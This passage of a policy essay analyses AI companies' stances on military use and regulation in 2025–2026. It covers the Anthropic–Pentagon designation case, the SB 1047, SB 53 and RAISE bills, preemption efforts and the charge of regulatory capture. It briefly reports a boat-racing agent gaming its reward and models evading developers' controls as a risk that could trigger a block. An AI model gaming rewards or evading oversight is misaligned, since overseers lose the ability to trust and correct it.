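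The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority replied that the military will need new versions, which Anthropic will have trained, and cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are true. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, but no test is certain to find a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

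The sharpest disagreement is over why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance" and the memorandum's references to the press. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Even if the court is right about the exclusion it reviewed, that does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for civilian work.

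By early December 2026, one designation was void and the other in force. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had described the Pentagon's plans to replace Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

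### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the president's order. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, and OpenAI published some of the wording. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says this clause refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not weaken it by rewriting the directive.

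But the directive never required a person to approve each strike, so the clause forbids much less than Anthropic's terms did. OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It runs the models only on cloud servers, with its own safeguards and staff involved, and argues that a weapon acting alone would need the model on board. Cloud-only use would keep the model out of a drone that has lost its connection, but would not prevent it from choosing targets for connected weapons. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangements "safety theater". Days later, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

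xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard without announcing exceptions. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose" on classified work. Google's contract reportedly says that its models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gives the company no veto over lawful operations. By the end of August the Pentagon's portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.

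These deals show that private actors will not prevent the harm by themselves, which is the second condition for intervention. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but the Pentagon could take that work to a competitor, and it soon found one.

### Who decides how an army uses AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters elect the president and Congress to decide which weapons are lawful. Amodei is unelected, and his company supplies the military, as a missile manufacturer does without choosing the targets. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Katsas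 was more concrete, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of an AI model shutting down during an operation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

The Pentagon's best evidence comes from a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility. But an officer with minutes to stop an attack would find it intolerable to have to call a company in San Francisco for permission, and the arrangement would put private executives in the chain of command.

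Anthropic agrees with much of the principle. In his February statement, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Turning down a job does not give a company control over the Pentagon. The argument from elected authority shows that the Pentagon may buy AI from another company, as Lin also accepted, but not that the government may stop third parties from dealing with a company that refused.

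The government would have a stronger argument if it had no other supplier. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models. If all of them imposed the same limits, the government could not buy a lawful capability, and the companies would in effect be setting defence policy. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might still object to a supplier that refused to help defend Taiwan.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is hard to dismiss, partly because the government's side relied on it too. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model decide whom to kill. The same concern applies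 to every supplier, since the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind.

Reliability is a temporary objection, however, so Anthropic's position on weapons is closer to "not yet" than to "never". Models improve quickly, and if one made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic would lose this reason to refuse. The Pentagon can also answer that its directive already requires realistic testing before anyone fields an autonomous weapon.

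The argument that the law has not caught up with AI will last longer, and it is strongest for surveillance. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and habits from data brokers, including some that they would need a warrant to demand directly. When analysts had to read the records themselves, the labor involved protected most people. An AI model could go through all of them and assemble a profile of every citizen without breaking any rule, so a limit to "all lawful uses" would offer little protection against this kind of surveillance.

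The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked any use the military intended in 2026. Refusing them still makes sense if the Pentagon does not want to renegotiate with a supplier each time its plans change, or if those plans might change soon.

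### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules that would bind the government itself. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for the police as well as the military. Existing law limits what soldiers may do within the country, but it was not meant for machines that a police department could buy. He would also stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans for surveillance.

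He would allow the weapons to be used against foreign enemies, and he wants democracies to build AI-powered drones together. But he would require the weapons, and any system that directs them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. Either a judge would control an "off switch", or the weapons and systems would be trained to comply.

Both versions raise the worry that persuaded the appeals court. An army that fears a supplier might stop its software in mid-operation is unlikely to welcome a judge who can do the same, and an enemy would try hard to steal or imitate the shutdown signal. Training a system to recognise illegitimate orders is riskier still, since it could mistake a lawful order for an illegitimate one and refuse it during a battle. The proposals are easier to defend for weapons that could be turned on a country's own population, where a mistaken shutdown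 does less harm and an unlawful order is the main danger. Amodei does not explain how the two sets of weapons would be kept apart if the same drone can be used against both an enemy and the country's own population.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, soon after the penalties. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. On weapons, the bill is stricter than Amodei's position because it would also cover operations abroad. A bipartisan bill from 2023 dealt only with nuclear launches. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The defence acts that Congress has passed mostly require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons, which makes them closer to transparency laws than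 to limits.

A statute would answer the main complaint on each side. Hegseth objects to unelected executives setting limits, and a statute would leave that to elected legislators. Anthropic objects that its limits bind only Anthropic, and a statute would apply to whichever company won the contract. Commanders would know before an operation what they could not do. Congress could enforce the limits by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on prohibited uses, though secrecy would make violations hard to discover.

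The case also shows a problem with the measures Amodei wants for other risks. The power to block dangerous models would belong to the same executive branch that Lin found had punished a company for its opinions, and that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Amodei's testing proposal does call for protection against "political favoritism", and after February that protection looks at least as important as the tests.

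### What the refusal cost Anthropic

A refusal that loses money is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. The Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year, which was less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. The revenue figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had reason to make them large, but the judge noted that the government had not rebutted them.

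Hegseth had described the penalty two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew the risk. It may have thought he was bluffing, since nobody had used the label against an American company before. It was also still exchanging contract drafts on 4 March, and a compromise then would have greatly reduced the consequences of refusing.

Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's support. Giving in would also have carried a risk, because Anthropic competes for researchers who care about safety, and some of them might have left. The government argued in court that the company's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her order had held off the worst of the damage. The stock market flotation that Anthropic had feared for went ahead in November, and the Associated Press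 called it the biggest ever.

Anthropic could not have counted on most of this when it refused. It knew about the threat, but the public sympathy came largely from the severity of the punishment, and a court might have left every penalty in place. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two uses, and better than any its rivals offered. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would accept a costly government rule, because Anthropic was defending its own right to set the terms.

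## What AI companies supported and opposed in actual bills

Since 2024, several bills have tested whether the companies whose leaders warn about AI will accept terms written by a legislature. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it was defending terms it had written itself, so that refusal was not such a test.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, nine months after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no model then on sale had reached. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm",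 such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If a violation led to harm, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold. The maximum for a repeat violation was 30 percent.

The bill was milder than what Altman had proposed in 2023 because it did not require a licence, but OpenAI still opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. OpenAI's argument for federal rules was stronger,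 since fifty sets of state rules would be a burden. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so in practice OpenAI's position would have left companies with no rule at all.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta, which gave away open-weight models, argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with them. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, but developers could still be sued. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model.

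Musk called it a "tough call" but said that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was training large models and would have had to comply, but so would OpenAI, which he was suing, so his support was not entirely against his own interest. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also urged the governor to sign the bill, though most of their employers opposed it.

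In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It mainly wanted to stop the state from punishing a company for poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. After a catastrophe, the quality of the company's safety plan would count for or against it in court. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted much of this, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

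Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. He also said it might give the public a false sense of security.

Amodei described his own part in a long post on X in December 2026, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) contains a full Chinese translation. He says he concluded early that Newsom would veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that Anthropic was then too small to count. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions himself and trying to soften the industry's opposition. An investor he does not name threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright. By his account, the other companies nearly changed their position but decided that even the amended bill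 was too strict.

The amendments therefore weakened the bill without saving it. The original would probably have failed too, so this doesn't prove that Amodei misjudged the politics. But his critics can reasonably complain that the concession on enforcement was also the one most useful to a developer.

### The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2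 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had already accepted federal or European safety commitments. After the bill became law, both companies sounded content, and Meta called it a positive step. Google was less visible, but TechNet, a trade group it belongs to, opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz praised some provisions for start-ups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

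SB 53 required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and a report on each major model. The same was true of companies that had made similar voluntary promises, though the law made those promises harder to abandon. Amodei rejects the charge that his company backed a weakened law. In the post that 凤凰网 translated, he says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but the bill's authors had to compromise to get one large company besides Anthropic to stay neutral.

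The revenue threshold is supposed to spare small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute this, and suggests that legislators look at what AI firms experience instead of trusting the exemption. A start-up that sells software built on Claude does not have to file reports under SB 53, but its supplier may pass on some of the cost of filing them.

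New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

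Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. That is true of the final law, but in June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the first version too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI also welcomed the final law. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz had called the bill "stupid", and AI investors later paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote it, when he ran for Congress.

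Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws, which also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Amodei calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country and says Anthropic played a key part in it. He also says SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

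The two companies disagreed more sharply over liability. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over mass deaths or $1 billion of damage if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. A company that expects its safeguards to work gives up little by staying liable for a catastrophe, so opposing the bill is a modestly costly signal.

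*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did had become law. A company's support for a modest law is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a strict one.

### Attempts to override state law

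Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A single federal rule would save companies from complying with many different state ones. But if Congress overrides the state rules and puts little or nothing in their place, the effect is deregulation.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House that March for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly pressed for the ban, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it. Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

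Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in that autumn's defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies that wanted certainty still needed Congress to act.

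The next proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for limits on state AI laws. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements, which include independent audits, would increase with the developer's size, and it would set uniform national standards in place of differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

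Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills approved by House committees had reached a full House vote. When Congress moves this slowly, overriding state law can leave a long gap before a federal rule replaces it, even if supporters of the override sincerely want one.

Anthropic had never opposed federal preemption of state laws in principle. When it explained how it would comply with SB 53, it asked for a federal transparency law "to ensure consistency across the country." It said the federal law had to be strong, and repeated this in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the June statement "a direct shot" at the White House's campaign against state laws. Four months later, a leak showed what Anthropic was privately offering Congress.

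### The draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Amodei says some offices had asked to see the company's June proposal in legislative language.

The Advanced AI Framework, proposed by Anthropic (2026), covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic warned that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. It proposed published standards for evaluators, recommended that governments explore licensing them, and suggested that a public agency could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random.

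Anthropic's leaked draft bill contained almost none of this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that the company under review could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, a danger Anthropic had described in June.

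The rules on blocking a model also changed between the framework and the draft. One of several options in the framework let the government act if an evaluator found significant catastrophic risk, if a report was missing, or if an evaluator had been given too little time or access. Any of these would be enough. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

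The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court, with a case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

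The framework had recommended that Congress override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have replaced SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 with a weaker regime. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.

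Some of the criticism went too far. Hashim acknowledges that the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws, and he thinks Anthropic's draft was better on security and on the automation of AI research. Anthropic's June framework had already listed going to court as one safeguard against abuse. The framework and the draft are also largely consistent on liability. The framework gave companies no immunity for complying with federal rules, and Anthropic says the draft preserved claims under state common law, so victims could still sue.

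### Anthropic's defence of the draft

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino promised to rewrite the override clause and to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that governments could abuse it. He also said the draft left the government's export controls and national security powers in place.

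Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it, because some possible harms cannot be undone. He thinks Anthropic fears having rules enforced against it more than it fears that the government will be unable to enforce them against anyone.

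In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes, accepting that the override clause was too broad and that the company should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was a quick attempt to put the June ideas into legal language, not a serious push to pass a law. He also made a new argument, that court review may make a rule that sounds lenient strict in practice. Agencies with unlimited power to block a product can become careless and approve too much, he argued, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge is forced to be rigorous.

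Amodei may be right about agencies, but his argument only supports making the Commerce Department give reasons. It does not justify a judge ignoring the expertise of the department and the evaluator, or weighing the harms of blocking more explicitly than the harms of not blocking. The June framework already had a better compromise between his position and Mowshowitz's. It allowed emergency measures to take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

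Amodei also says Anthropic's private statements match its published ones. The draft contradicts this on the standards for evaluators as well as on state law. The difference could be due to haste, as he says, or to a judgement about what Congress would pass. But a company's lawyers tend to be careful about the clauses that worry them most, and the draft was most detailed where it protected developers from the government.

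### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger measures. Trahan is now the only lead sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, because Obernolte has not joined it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, and the table shows them alongside Anthropic's two texts.

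| Text | Who checks the models | How the government can block one | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, under published standards and perhaps licences | Several options, including acting on an evaluator's finding | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in federal court | Frontier AI laws overridden |
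| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | A new Commerce Department regulator has the power to block | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Need not act, since no advanced model may be released without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The commerce secretary can stop a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |

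The bills differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, so uncertainty would favour release, whereas under MONITOR, a licensing law, it would favour delay. This difference largely decides the outcome when nobody can yet say what a new model adds to an attacker's skills, which is roughly the case with biological weapons.

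SAFE goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for harm that their models cause third parties through unintended actions, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which is the bill's main weakness.

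None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a large change since July, when even the leading safety bill would have. But only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and none of the three is law.

In his December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would back the measures in his latest essay. These include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods before AI is used to build its successor, with federal law mainly setting a minimum standard for the states. He did not endorse any of the three bills by name. OpenAI's published position is weaker on whether an evaluator can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the proposal OpenAI released eight days before Anthropic's June proposal and found that its evaluator could not. OpenAI's September request for mandatory "gates" before deployment may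 go further, depending on who controls them.

### Warnings and positions compared

The table includes Meta and Andreessen Horowitz for comparison, since neither has warned of catastrophe.

| Company | Warning | SB 1047 | State transparency laws | Overriding state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bioweapons, job losses, autonomous weapons | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Endorsed SB 53, criticised the first RAISE bill, supported the final RAISE Act and SB 315 | Opposed the 2025 ban, but drafted a broad override in 2026 |
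| OpenAI | Extinction, loss of control | Opposed | Lobbied against SB 53, welcomed the amended RAISE Act, later asked California to expand SB 53 | Asked for it in 2025 |
| xAI (Musk) | AI potentially worse than nuclear weapons | Supported | No prominent position; sued California over a separate law on training data | No prominent position |
| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Little public comment; its trade group opposed SB 53 | Asked for it in 2025 |
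| Meta | None; LeCun, then its chief scientist, dismissed the fear | Opposed | Lobbied against SB 53, then called it a positive step | Lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None | Opposed | Critical of SB 53, hostile to RAISE | Supported it |

Executives' warnings are a poor predictor of their companies' positions on bills, and the burden a bill would place on a company is a much better one. Altman and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, yet OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 alongside Meta, whose chief scientist thought the fear was absurd. Companies accepted laws requiring them to publish mostly what they already published, with fines they could easily afford, and several did so only after the bill had passed or legislators had weakened it. They resisted bills that would expose them to large lawsuits or let a state stop a release.

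Anthropic fits this pattern less well than the others. It gave SB 1047 cautious support when the other large developers, except Musk's, opposed it, and it opposed the ten-year ban. In June 2026 it proposed that governments should be able to block a model, while Altman, who had asked for licensing in 2023, was urging Congress to reject it. Yet when Anthropic worked on the text of bills in 2024 and 2026, it asked for the state to intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic gives it good reason to fear arbitrary enforcement now, but that cannot explain its 2024 request. Amodei's belief that early rules tend to target the wrong things could explain both requests, and so could a developer's ordinary wish to decide when to release a product.

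## The accusation of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said publicly that Anthropic supported state laws because they would hurt smaller competitors. He was responding to an essay that says little about legislation.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is the text of a speech that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, published on 13 October 2025. Clark compares humanity to a child who fears the shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he says, the light reveals "true creatures" that their makers don't fully understand, and he is "deeply afraid". Anthropic's newest model at the time sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. AI had also begun to write parts of the code for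 its successors, and developers still could not reliably get a system to pursue the goals they intended. Clark and Amodei had seen this problem at OpenAI in 2016, when a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game kept setting its boat on fire to collect points and never finished the race.

Clark made few policy demands. He wanted the public to demand information from AI companies about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, and he used the words "force us" three times. But he also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a plan to exploit such a crisis.

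Sacks replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is exaggerated. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, many of them on deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and similar matters where Anthropic had no prominent role. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that started the fight over frontier models, and Anthropic asked him to weaken it. Sacks's claim is stronger for SB 53, which no other large developer endorsed before it became law.

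Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things and had turned to California only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine and argued that simple rules now could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that had held back nuclear power.

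Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He also praised Microsoft, on whose board he sat. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, but this did not support the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic.

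Sacks had interests of his own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Venture capitalists own stakes in the kind of start-ups he said he was protecting.

Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups buy Claude, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

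That is a good answer for most start-ups, but some are Anthropic's competitors rather than its customers. Anthropic loses money if a firm that builds a legal research tool on top of Claude fails, but it may gain if a firm that trains its own model fails. It could sincerely want its customers to prosper and still benefit from a rule that burdens its competitors.

Some observers responded to the accusation by judging whether Anthropic's people were sincere. Albergotti (2025), drawing on years of covering companies, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI far more than Sacks does, agreed that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Neither judgement rebuts Sacks's charge, because the economic theory behind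 it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

### How a rule can serve the companies it binds

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this claim to AI. On this account, industry prevails because each firm has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses a dollar, which is too little to lobby over, while each firm gains $20 million, which can pay for many lobbyists.

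Stigler thought an established industry would rather control who may enter its market than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He noted that the federal board that licensed American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since the board's creation in 1938. Industries also try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. For a company that sells access to a closed model, an open-weight model is such a substitute.

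Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it often grows out of ordinary contact between officials and firms, especially in technical fields where the firms know far more and officials find it hard not to defer to them. Frontier AI fits that description well, since most of what governments know about a new model comes from its developer.

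Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the moral side in 1983. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked these laws because they removed legal competition on Sundays. The two groups didn't need to meet, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and the bootleggers had money to help the politicians who did.

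Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz applied the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to AI in June 2023. He cast researchers who fear catastrophe as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to place because the same people hold the moral belief and own shares in the company.

Yandle's story also doesn't show whether the rule is bad. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it. The theory predicts that commercial supporters will care most about the details and will push for the version of the rule that protects them, so who must comply is better evidence than the speeches.

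A company might ask for a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from such a rise in costs. A 1965 Supreme Court case concerned an alleged example, in which large, mechanised coal companies agreed to high union wages across the industry. The wages hurt them much less than they hurt small mines that dug coal by hand.

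### A worked example

A hypothetical rule costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $10 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. A second version of the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The $10 million figure is invented, but the revenue threshold comes from SB 53.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
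| Market leader | $10 billion | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Challenger near the frontier | $600 million | 1.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
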